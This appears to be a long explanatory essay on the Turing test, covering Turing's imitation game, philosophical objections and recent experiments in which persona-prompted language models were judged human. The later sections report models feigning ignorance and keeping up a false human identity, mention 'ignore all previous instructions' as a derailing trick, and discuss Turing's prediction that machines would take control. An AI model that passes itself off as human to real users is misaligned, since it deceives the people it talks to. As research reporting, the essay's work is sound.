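# The Turing test and the question of a test for social control

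## Turing's imitation game and what a behavioural test is

The Turing test is a way of judging a machine by its side of a typed conversation. A person questions two hidden parties, one human and one machine, and then says which is which. The machine passes if questioners cannot reliably tell it from the human. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. Researchers have since proposed similar tests for creativity, empathy and even moral agency, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Another candidate is social control, meaning dependable power over what a group of people does. Whether a test on Turing's model could measure social control depends a good deal on how his own test works.

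### The rules of the game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, first described the imitation game as a game for three people, a man, a woman and a questioner of either sex. The questioner sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the questioner answer wrongly. If asked about his hair, for example, he may claim to wear it in a woman's cut, with the longest strands about nine inches. The woman tries to help the questioner, and Turing thought that her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the real woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing.

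All messages between the rooms are in writing, ideally by teleprinter (a typewriter that sends its text down a wire), so that the interrogator can't use voices as clues.

Turing then asked whether, if a machine took the man's part, the questioner would decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with this one.

Turing was a little careless about who plays against the machine. Read literally, his paper has the machine compete with a woman to convince the questioner that it is the woman, and some commentators read it that way. But later in the paper the machine's opponent is a man, and in a 1952 broadcast Turing spoke of the machine pretending to be a man. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to the paper, thinks it rather unlikely that Turing meant to test whether a machine could impersonate a woman. In the version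 most people now know, a machine plays against a person of either sex, and the questioner knows that one of the two is a machine.

The typed channel hides voices and also draws what Turing called "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities". He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, or in penalising it for losing a beauty contest. The questions can still cover a very wide range. In his examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player declines to write the sonnet, claiming never to have been able to write poetry, and takes about thirty seconds to give an answer to the sum that is wrong by 100. The mistake may well be deliberate, because fast, faultless arithmetic would give a machine away. Copeland lists a long pause and a plausible mistake among the tactics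 a machine could use.

Players in the imitation game may brag about their charm, strength or heroism as much as they please, but the questioner cannot demand a practical demonstration. This restriction matters for any attempt to extend the game beyond thinking. If a machine produced a detailed plan for winning over a town council, the game would test how human the plan sounded but not whether it would work.

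Turing also described other versions of the game. In 1948 he sketched one in which the questioner plays chess against a program and a human and tries to tell them apart. *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion, replaces the lone questioner with a jury, and the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jurors.

### Why Turing did not define thinking

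Turing rejected the idea of settling whether machines can think by first defining "machine" and "think". He argued that if the definitions had to follow ordinary usage, both they and the answer would have to come from a survey such as a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. Later in the paper he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", although he expected usage to change so much by the end of the twentieth century that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

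Turing took the same position two years later. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes him telling his radio audience, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking." He saw no need to agree on one. Machines that passed could simply be called "Grade A" machines.

Turing offered a criterion for recognising thinking, which Copeland distinguishes from a definition using the example of breathing. Anyone who breathes unaided is alive, but so is a patient on a ventilator, so unaided breathing cannot be what "alive" means. It is a sufficient condition for being alive but not a necessary one, and Turing treated success in the game as the same kind of condition for thinking. He granted that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was so unlike human thought that the machine would lose. He thought this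 objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well.

So passing the test is some evidence of thinking, though philosophers still dispute how much, and failing it is very little evidence that thinking is absent. This asymmetry does little harm when the aim is to detect thinking. It would be a bigger problem in a test for something dangerous, because people would most want to rely on a failure, as evidence that the danger is absent.

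### The 70 per cent prediction

The figure often used as a pass mark comes from a forecast in the paper, which sets no pass mark itself. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He had in mind machines with storage for about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits (125 megabytes), some six thousand times his figure for the Manchester computer of the day.

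If the questioner is right 70 per cent of the time, the machine fools the questioner the other 30 per cent, and many people have since treated that 30 per cent as the threshold for passing. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025), a study of language models and art criticism, calls it "Turing's original benchmark". In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges at a competition, and reports followed that it had passed the Turing test.

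There are good reasons to reject this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the test from Turing's prediction. On its account, a tester can adjust the percentage, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges, and Turing fixed them only to predict how well computers would do by 2000. The test could therefore be sound even if his prediction was wrong. The same entry mentions a program called PC Therapist that fooled half of its judges in 1991. If fooling 30 per cent of the judges in any small competition were enough, the test would already have been passed that year.

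Thirty per cent is also an odd threshold. A questioner who guessed would be right half the time, so one who is right 70 times in 100 is still telling machine from human at well above chance. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) calls the 30 per cent figure arbitrary and treats 50 per cent as a better threshold, because at that point questioners do no better than guessing.

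Asked on the radio in 1952 about a game with no questions barred, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance. He may have grown more cautious since 1950. The simpler explanation, which fits Proudfoot's account, is that his 1950 forecast described an intermediate stage and that passing the test meant something harder.

Turing never fully specified what would count as a pass. He set no duration or number of rounds, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, and scholars still disagree about the scoring. Some use the 30 per cent figure, some use chance, and some compare the machine's results with those of the game between the man and the woman. The last rule has the best claim to be Turing's own, because it appears in the sentence with which he replaced the original question. Under this rule, if questioners pick wrongly in 40 per cent of the games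 between men and women, the machine has to cause errors in 40 per cent of its games. If the men succeed only 20 per cent of the time, the machine needs only 20 per cent.

### Behaviour, proxies and baselines

Turing's test is a behavioural test, in which a judge assesses a system only by what it does, not by how it works inside. Similarly, a driving examiner watches how the candidate handles a junction without examining the candidate's brain. One reason Turing took this approach is that he wanted to admit machines whose builders had developed them largely by experiment and could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. Inspecting the inside of such a machine might not help the judge. Proudfoot adds that people already judge each other by their ordinary dealings with one another, without looking inside.

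Testers usually measure behaviour as a proxy for something that nobody can measure directly. School grades, for example, are a proxy for how much a pupil has learned, but a pupil can cram for an exam, get a good grade and forget everything by summer. In the imitation game, how often questioners misidentify the players is a proxy for thinking.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. A mathematics exam written in long, complicated sentences has poor construct validity if pupils who can do the mathematics fail because they read slowly. In Turing's game, the worry is that the judges' error rate reflects the machine's talent for evasion. Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", which on Proudfoot's account would include posing as a foreigner with a limited grasp of local culture and vocabulary. The chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old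 Ukrainian boy. A judge who makes allowances for a foreign child no longer tests some of what the game is meant to measure.

A score also needs a point of comparison. Knowing that a program solved a crossword in six minutes tells you little unless you know that regular solvers take twenty. The twenty minutes are the human baseline, the result that people get on the same test. Turing's game includes a baseline because the contest between the man and the woman shows how often a human impostor succeeds. As a further safeguard, the hidden player in his jury version is sometimes a human. Turing saw that jurors might otherwise call every player a machine without proper consideration, to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled by one.

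The human baseline in a Turing test, meaning how often questioners judge real people to be human, can change even when the people do not. Questioners sometimes fail to recognise a real human, and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* attributes this to changing assumptions about machines, since humans are easier to pick out when the alternative is a poor chatbot than when it might be a good one.

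Finally, testers distinguish capability, which is what a system can do when it tries or is told to, from propensity, which is what it tends to do without instructions. A locksmith can open all her neighbours' front doors but normally opens only her own. Turing's game measures a capability. The rules tell the machine to pass for human, so success shows that it can, but not that it would in normal use. A propensity can also mask a capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical machine that refuses, on moral grounds, to lie. However intelligent it was, it would lose as soon as the questioner asked whether it was a machine. The distinction is hard to avoid when testing for power over people, because a system that could control a population but has no tendency to do so poses a different problem from one that keeps trying and fails.

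### Turing on machines taking control

Turing considered power when he answered an objection that he labelled "heads in the sand" in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the objection as a fear that people would lose their best reason for feeling superior to everything else, that better thinkers might supplant them, and that machines might come to dominate them. As the entry points out, none of this is an argument that machines cannot think, though it is at most a reason not to build them.

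Turing returned to the subject in a BBC radio talk in May 1951. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species ought to feel greatly humbled. If the danger came at all, he thought it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. Turing (1951) went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He expected machine thinking, once it had started, to outstrip human powers before long. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, and referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

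Readers disagree about how seriously to take Turing's prediction that machines would take control. Copeland once dismissed it as "comic-strip stuff", while others read it as satire with a serious point. In either case, Turing went from machines that outthink people to machines that control them with a single "therefore", and he proposed no way to test that step. His imitation game would not test it, because the questioner picks the subjects and gives the verdict, and the most a machine can do is make one person wrongly believe it is human. Turing replaced a vague question about thinking with a game that anyone with a teleprinter could run. Whether anyone could devise a similar game for control is still an open question.

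## Does passing the test show intelligence?

Turing put forward success in the imitation game as a way of recognising thinking, and philosophers have argued ever since about whether it works. In this debate "intelligence" means having thought or reason at all. It does not mean the quality that makes one pupil cleverer than another. The usual argument for the test is short:

1. Open conversation can probe any subject.
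2. Only an intelligent thing could keep up human-like answers across all those subjects.
3. Therefore a machine that passes the test is intelligent.

### Definition, sufficient condition or evidence

How much a defender of the Turing test has to prove depends on what they claim. The strongest claim is that the test defines intelligence, so that being intelligent just means being able to pass. A single conceivable exception would refute this definition, whether an unintelligent machine that passes or an intelligent one that fails. A more cautious defender follows Turing and treats passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. The weakest claim is that passing is evidence of intelligence, much as a positive result on a medical test is evidence of disease. The test would not be worthless as evidence if a few mindless machines passed, just as a medical test is not worthless because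 it gives a few false positives.

In 1976, the philosopher James Moor defended the view that passing the test is evidence of intelligence. Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, quotes him as calling the test "a source of good inductive evidence". Moor also doubted that Turing could drop the question of whether machines think. He argued that nobody would care that a computer had learned one more game unless the game had some connection with thinking.

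Another philosopher, Douglas Stalker, replied in 1978 that a computational procedure explained a machine's success better than intelligence did. Moor answered that intelligence explained it at least as well. Moor seems to have the better argument, because both explanations can be true. A person's brain also follows some physical procedure when the person talks, and few people conclude that the person isn't thinking.

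According to Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, critics of the test think of intelligence as something like a cold, while defenders think of it as something like fluency in Italian. A boy who wants to miss school can cough and groan without having a cold, because a cold requires a germ as well as symptoms. But if a man has chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say that he is only pretending to be fluent.

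### What the judges ask

The first premise is nearly true. A typed conversation can cover any subject that people can discuss. It cannot show whether a player who describes riding a bicycle could ride one, but this matters little if the aim is to detect thought.

The difficulty is that the judges can ask about anything but might not do so. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), an influential attack on behavioural accounts of intelligence, Ned Block uses this episode to argue that a more elaborate but equally mindless program might fool almost anyone. He thought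 it silly to make the nature of intelligence depend on how gullible people happen to be. Judges can also fail an intelligent machine because they recognise its "machinish" style.

Even a careful judge hears only a small sample of what a machine might say. Shieber uses a partly red dartboard to illustrate what we can learn from a sample. Suppose someone throws darts at it at random, and three quarters of them land in the red. After four darts, the red part could easily still be less than half the board, but after a hundred that is very unlikely. The same reasoning applies to conversations. Suppose judges pick *k* conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine gives sensible answers in three quarters of them. A machine that could handle only half of all possible conversations would do this well with a probability below *e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup>, which is about 1 in 500 for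 100 conversations and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000.

The calculation holds only if judges choose their questions at random, and real judges don't. They tend to open with greetings and small talk about the weather or where the other person lives, which programmers can prepare for. Shieber gives the example of a "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well. The transcript looks impressive to outsiders, who cannot tell that the questioner avoided other topics. Shieber concludes that a Turing test gives proof only to the judge who asks the questions.

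The judges also need to know that the machine is working alone. Shieber wrote a six-line program that can pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, so that both judges are talking to a human.

### Block's table of replies

Block's main argument is against the second premise, and it does not rely on foolish judges. He grants, for the sake of argument, that there is some perfect standard for what counts as a sensible reply. He also grants that intelligence might be a capacity to reply sensibly, so that someone who is paralysed or who chooses to act stupid still counts as intelligent. Then he describes a machine that has the capacity and, he says, no intelligence:

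1. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party's side makes sense. The list is finite, because people can only type so much in an hour.
2. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers write them all as one character would, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.
3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line.
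4. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, picks one and types its fourth line, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible answer to whatever the judge types, but it only searches a list, and Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good joke, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant until someone notices how he does it.

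Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He claims that some ways of producing sensible answers, such as searching a list, involve no intelligence. He doesn't restrict thinking to brains like ours, and would call Martians intelligent even if their psychology worked quite differently.

The list would be enormous. Block takes an estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them mean something. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible conversations. The machine can store fewer, because it needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge says fifty of the sentences, the machine still needs about 10<sup>750</sup> replies.

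Other assumptions make the total larger. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the judge up to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words. He estimates about 10<sup>17,500</sup> entries, but the figures he multiplies give about 10<sup>18,350</sup>.

Block replies that size doesn't matter, because the machine only has to be logically possible. This is a fair answer to the claim that "intelligent" means "able to pass the test". If that definition were right, an unintelligent machine that passed would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, but Block has described one without contradiction.

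The objection is much weaker against a claim about real machines. Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, point out that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the game thinks. This limit makes a large difference, though McDermott says he cannot see what difference it makes. A detective can treat a fingerprint as proof that a suspect was in the room without ruling out a universe in which fingerprints form by chance.

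### Why nobody could build it

Shieber replies to Block by calculating how long a machine with stored replies could last. He assumes that people speak about 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The figure of five bits is low because English is fairly predictable. At about 16.7 bits a second, each extra second of talk multiplies the number of possible conversations, and the size of the store needed, by about 100,000.

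He then supposes that the entire universe is a memory, with one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physics can distinguish. This gives about 10<sup>184</sup> bits. The storage needed, which multiplies by 100,000 every second, exceeds that number after about 37 seconds. A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), also allows for the time signals need to travel across the store, which cuts the limit to about 27 seconds. A ball of storage a mile in radius, holding a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, would run out of room in less than six seconds.

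These results hardly change under different assumptions. A universe ten times as old would add only 0.6 seconds. A machine that covered only half of the possible conversations would gain about 0.06 seconds. People type more slowly than they speak, so the limits for a typed test should be longer. At 40 words a minute they would be five times as long, but the limit for the ball with a one-mile radius would still be less than half a minute.

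Block had anticipated such a limit and suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe. A store the size of a human head could then hold the whole list, perhaps with help from electron-sized scribes. Shieber answers that the physics of gravity limits how much information any region can hold, whatever its matter is made of. On that basis, the capacity of the universe falls to about 10<sup>120</sup> bits.

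So a judge who passes a machine after a long, unpredictable conversation need not worry that it was looking up every answer. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and accepts that some other argument against the test might succeed.

A machine might pass the test without intelligence by combining memory with tricks. Block noticed that the machine doesn't have to be perfect, because people misread questions, get bored and ramble. With tricks like ELIZA's, it might do as well as an ordinary person using far fewer stored replies than the full list. This possibility is more worrying than the full list because people can build programs that work this way.

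McDermott doubts that tricks would be enough to pass the test. Suppose a judge says he is called Pradeep and later asks the machine what his name is. A full list of replies would need separate entries for every name the judge might have given. A programmer can save that space by having the program store the name and repeat it when asked. The program will need similar methods for keeping track of the topic, working out what "it" refers to and drawing conclusions. By the time it could handle an hour of hard questions, its programmers would have solved many of the main problems of artificial intelligence, and it would no longer be obvious that the program was just a collection of tricks. McDermott puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a simple program could pass. That seems right for a long test with determined judges, but tricks could well be enough to pass a five-minute test with casual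 ones.

McDermott also questions whether the full list would be as stupid as a toaster. He imagines that scientists have a working computer model of a human mind, and that automatic rules for rewriting programs turn it into a table of replies. No programmer has thought up the replies, so they don't come from anyone else's intelligence. If the original program had a mind, he sees no good reason to deny one to the rewritten version. However, the rewriting might remove what made the original intelligent, and the argument assumes that running the right program could be enough for a mind.

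### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle denied that assumption. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by shape, follows the instructions and passes out other characters, which Chinese speakers read as fluent answers. The person is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but understands none of the conversation. Searle concludes that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking" and that running one cannot on its own produce intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something.

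Searle regarded brains as machines that think, and held that any machine with the same causal powers could think too. His argument also doesn't need an impossibly large store of replies. The instructions could be compact, with rules for working out new replies, so Shieber's calculation doesn't apply to them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six standard replies. The best known is the systems reply, which accepts that the person doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system does, including the instructions and the person's notes. On this view, the person is like a single brain cell, which nobody expects to understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the instructions and work outdoors. The person would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that the person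 would then be carrying out a second process of thought without having access to it, and neither side has persuaded the other.

Another reply starts from the fact that people cannot look into each other's minds. Stevan Harnad (1991) observes in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that in practice everyone uses some form of Turing test on everyone else. If fluent, sensible conversation is enough evidence that a neighbour understands, it seems unfair to demand more from a machine. A reasonable answer is that a neighbour also has a human brain and had a human childhood, so conversation is only part of the evidence that the neighbour understands, and a machine lacks the rest.

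Shieber dismisses Searle's argument as resting on "an article of faith". That is a little harsh, but the argument does depend heavily on what people feel about the person in the room. Even Block did not go as far as Searle, and held that some systems made up of people shuffling symbols would be intelligent.

If Searle is right, though, a machine that merely follows rules could give exactly the same answers as one that understands, so the test would give no evidence about understanding in his sense. It could still give evidence that a machine can reason, use what it knows and cope with new problems, which is what many people want to know when they ask whether it is intelligent.

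### Intelligent things that would fail

Many intelligent things could also fail the test, which is a problem if passing it defines intelligence. Turing pointed out that slow arithmetic would soon give away a person pretending to be a computer. Nobody would conclude from this that the person couldn't think. A machine has to hide its fast arithmetic to pass, so the test also penalises abilities that might make the machine worth building.

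Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that hiding superhuman skills would not be enough for a machine to pass. He proposed questions that people answer without knowing how. A judge might ask how good "Flugly" would be as the name of a glamorous film star or of a child's teddy bear. Most English speakers would find it much better for the bear, though nobody taught them this. A judge could also ask for ratings of purses as weapons or banana splits as medicine. The judge would ask many people the same questions beforehand and then see which player's ratings were closer to theirs.

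French thought that the answers depend on a vast network of associations that people build up by living in a human body and culture. Judges could therefore identify a machine without that history, however well it could think. He compared the test to one devised by islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. Their test counts an object as flying only if they can't distinguish it from a seagull, so helicopters and bats fail.

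French's argument works very well against the test as a definition of intelligence. His further claim, that only something that had lived a human life could pass, now looks less secure. Language models learn from an immense amount of human writing, which may contain traces of many of the associations that make "Flugly" a poor name for a film star. A machine could perhaps learn these associations without living a human life. But this would only help machines that had studied people, and an intelligent alien that had not would still fail.

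Alexandre Kabbach takes the point about resemblance further in *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), arguing that the test favours people who seem normal over humans in general. Ordinary people make spelling mistakes, forget things and get sums wrong, so a machine has to do the same. Its mistakes also have to be ones that ordinary people make. Someone who misspells "accommodation" seems normal, but someone who misspells "cat" and gets "accommodation" right does not.

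Kabbach distinguished this ordinary intelligence from "artificial smartness", the correct and exceptional performance that people want from products such as ChatGPT. He argued that such models were unlikely to pass the test, because "who needs machines that make mistakes?", but allowed that developers could train them to behave otherwise. Language models have passed when researchers told them to play a particular kind of person, which is more consistent with his point about normality than with his forecast.

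Human players know they are competing to look human, so they may act as they think a normal person should. Kabbach notes that the test then measures people's idea of normal behaviour more than how people actually behave. An eccentric person who answers honestly might lose to a machine that has learned to give conventional answers.

### If intelligence depends on the judge

Most of these critics assume that intelligence is in the machine and that the judge detects it rather unreliably. In *Rethinking Turing's Test* (2013), Proudfoot argues instead that Turing regarded intelligence as response-dependent, meaning that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how people respond to it. Colour is the usual comparison. On one common view, a tomato is red because it looks red to normal observers in normal light. Similarly, a machine would be intelligent if it seemed so to an average questioner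 in an unrestricted imitation game.

Turing's own writing supports this. In the 1948 report where he sketched the chess version of the game, he called intelligence an "emotional concept". He thought that whether we judge an object to be behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the object's properties. Two people could therefore disagree about the same machine if one of them had worked out the rules it followed and no longer found it impressive.

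On this interpretation, Block's complaint about gullible judges is much weaker. If intelligence depends partly on people's responses, the test's reliance on them is no objection. But not every response counts. ELIZA didn't become intelligent when Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to be alone with it, just as a tomato doesn't turn grey when someone looks at it in the dark. Proudfoot sees the rules of the game as a safeguard. The questioner is suspicious, can ask about anything and can compare the machine with a real person, and so is less likely to be fooled by a few friendly phrases.

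This interpretation makes the choice of judges part of what intelligence is. Turing referred to an "average" questioner, and said in 1952 that the jurors should not be experts on machines. If the judge's response is part of what makes a machine intelligent, excluding experts makes sense for the same reason that people don't settle the colour of a tomato by asking someone who sees it through a microscope. But if the judge's role is to detect something in the machine, excluding experts is strange, because the best judges would be the people who are hardest to fool.

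It is also unclear who the average questioner is. Kabbach argues that no single person fits the description, and that the average has to come from combining many judges' verdicts. Those judges will still belong to a particular place and time. They and the players also need to share roughly the same idea of normal behaviour, which nobody can guarantee when the conversation can turn to any subject. Juries of Norwegian pensioners and Brazilian students might reach different verdicts on the same machine. On Proudfoot's interpretation, both verdicts could be correct if each counts only for that jury's own community.

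A worse problem is that the average questioner's response changes over time as people learn how machines talk. A program that seems intelligent one year may seem obviously mechanical ten years later. If intelligence depends on the average response, the program has lost its intelligence without changing. Proudfoot could avoid this by using the judges of a particular period as the standard, but any choice of period looks arbitrary. Her view is therefore more convincing as an account of what Turing meant than of what intelligence is.

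### What passing is worth

Passing the test does not work as a definition of intelligence, because Block's list could conceivably pass without being intelligent, and something intelligent could fail French's questions. The claim that passing is sufficient for intelligence is easier to defend. Block's list refutes that claim if it covers every conceivable machine, but not if it covers only machines that someone could build. Even then, there may be other ways to pass without intelligence, and a short test with lenient judges leaves room for tricks.

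That leaves Moor's reading, that passing is evidence of intelligence. The evidence can be strong when the conversations are long, the judges are sceptical and choose their own questions, and nobody is helping the machine, but it is weak after five minutes of small talk. Moor accepted that the evidence can also change when people learn more about how the machine works. For example, someone who discovers that a program was passing its questions to a person in another room should stop crediting the program with the answers.

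## What happened when language models passed

For most of the test's history, people argued about what a pass would prove when nobody had built a machine that could pass. Then in 2025, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released a preprint reporting that large language models had passed. Large language models, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce plausible replies. The journal PNAS published the finished paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), in May 2026. It also describes a repeat of the experiment with longer conversations, which they ran in case the original five minutes had been too short.

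### The experiment

Each game had a questioner and two hidden players, one person and one program. The questioner chatted with both at once on a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app. Messages were limited to 300 characters. The programs paused before replying, with longer pauses for longer messages, because an instant paragraph would have looked suspicious. After at most five minutes, the questioner chose which player was human, rated their confidence and explained the choice. Each participant played eight rounds, half as questioner and half as hidden player, without learning after each round whether the questioner had chosen correctly.

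Some earlier experiments used a simpler game with a single hidden player, either a person or a program. In one, questioners judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time. The three-party game should be harder for a program, because the questioner can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. Jones and Bergen note that questioners in earlier three-party tests correctly identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

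Jones and Bergen ran the experiment first with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The Prolific group was older, with an average age of 39 against 21. The two groups played 1,023 games in total, with a median of eight messages per game. Jones and Bergen preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on record in advance so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

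The hidden programs were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, the imitation psychotherapist from the 1960s. The language models worked from a prompt, a set of written instructions. The basic prompt stated that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the questioner that it was human, and it included the rules and some recent news. A longer prompt added the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen picked this persona after trying out five prompts and seven models.

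The table gives the share of games in which the questioner picked the program as the human.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

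### What 50 per cent means, and what 73 per cent means

The pass mark is 50 per cent, the score that guessing would give. Two people competing against each other would also win half their games on average, since one of them wins each game.

If questioners clicked at random, any program would also score 50 per cent, however bad it was. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. Questioners picked it as the human in only 23 per cent of games, far below chance, so most of them were paying attention.

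It is also hard to show that a rate equals 50 per cent, because finding no significant difference from 50 per cent is not enough. The undergraduates picked LLaMa with a persona in 49 of 108 games. That is not significantly below half, but with so few games the true rate could be from about 36 to 55 per cent, so LLaMa's pass with the undergraduates is rather weak. This problem doesn't affect GPT-4.5, which both groups picked significantly more often than the real person.

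A rate of 73 per cent is a strange result for a test of whether people can tell two things apart, because reversing the questioners' verdicts would have identified the human 73 per cent of the time. The questioners must have been responding to some real difference between GPT-4.5 and the human players, but they misread it. Jones and Bergen accept that in one sense this looks like a failure to be indistinguishable, but they reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people played, the one with the livelier manner might usually win, and a program only has to seem more human than most people do. They add that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

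### What the questioners looked for

Turing imagined a questioner who would ask for a sonnet, a chess move and a sum. Questioners tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of the games. In 61 per cent they made small talk, such as asking about the other player's job or day, and in 50 per cent they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19 per cent they asked outright whether the other player was human. Many games had more than one kind of question.

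The popular questions about the weather and human experiences worked badly, perhaps because the models had learned from so much writing on those subjects. Questioners were best at telling models from people when they typed something bizarre or used a known trick for derailing language models, such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few tried either. These methods may not fully explain the better results, because the people who thought of them may have been better questioners anyway.

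Questioners most often explained their verdicts by citing a player's writing style, such as a typo (27 per cent), or how the conversation flowed (23 per cent). Some could only say that one player felt right. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when they were based on how directly a player handled questions or on what the player didn't know. To pass as human, a language model therefore has to feign ignorance.

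Even some of ELIZA's victories came about this way. Many questioners picked ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to behave. "I don't think AI would be so rude," one wrote. A few may have mistaken a simple program for an intelligent one, as Block had worried gullible people would.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a player fits the questioner's idea of a human, or departs from the questioner's idea of a machine. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen says, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness." He thinks the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, without displaying knowledge. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and says they seem to be very good at it. The human player can win by being honest, but the program has to keep up a false identity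 for the whole conversation.

### The persona prompt

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell from 73 per cent to 36 and LLaMa from 56 to 38. The undergraduates could tell both models from people, but the Prolific group could not do so reliably. GPT-4o, which played only without a persona, did no better than ELIZA. This is weak evidence of what GPT-4o can do, because questioners in an earlier two-party test judged it human 77 per cent of the time when it had a persona.

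A sceptic could say that the credit for passing belongs to Jones and Bergen, who wrote a good persona for the model. They reply that every program needs instructions, ELIZA included, and that a language model without any would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no prompt. This reply works well if the question is whether a machine can pass for human, but less well if the question is what the machine can work out for itself, because the basic prompt had already told the models the goal. In the university's account, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

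A later model seems to have worked out how to pose as an ordinary person. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and asked the model to write its own prompt. It wrote the part of a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. The prompt's stated aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to be credible as an ordinary person. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human player's answers, which helped the model somewhat because judges could no longer use length as a clue.

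Segersven and Henttonen predicted the model would fail. Finnish makes up a small part of the text models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Earlier research had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis had trouble passing as majority Finns in a similar game. Yet in 36 games, the judges made 17 correct final verdicts and 16 wrong ones, and were undecided in 3.

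The judges went wrong in large part because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They relied on it in 23 exchanges and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Language usually gives away people who impersonate members of another group, but in this experiment the model was the one that wrote colloquially, and the judges didn't expect a machine to be able to.

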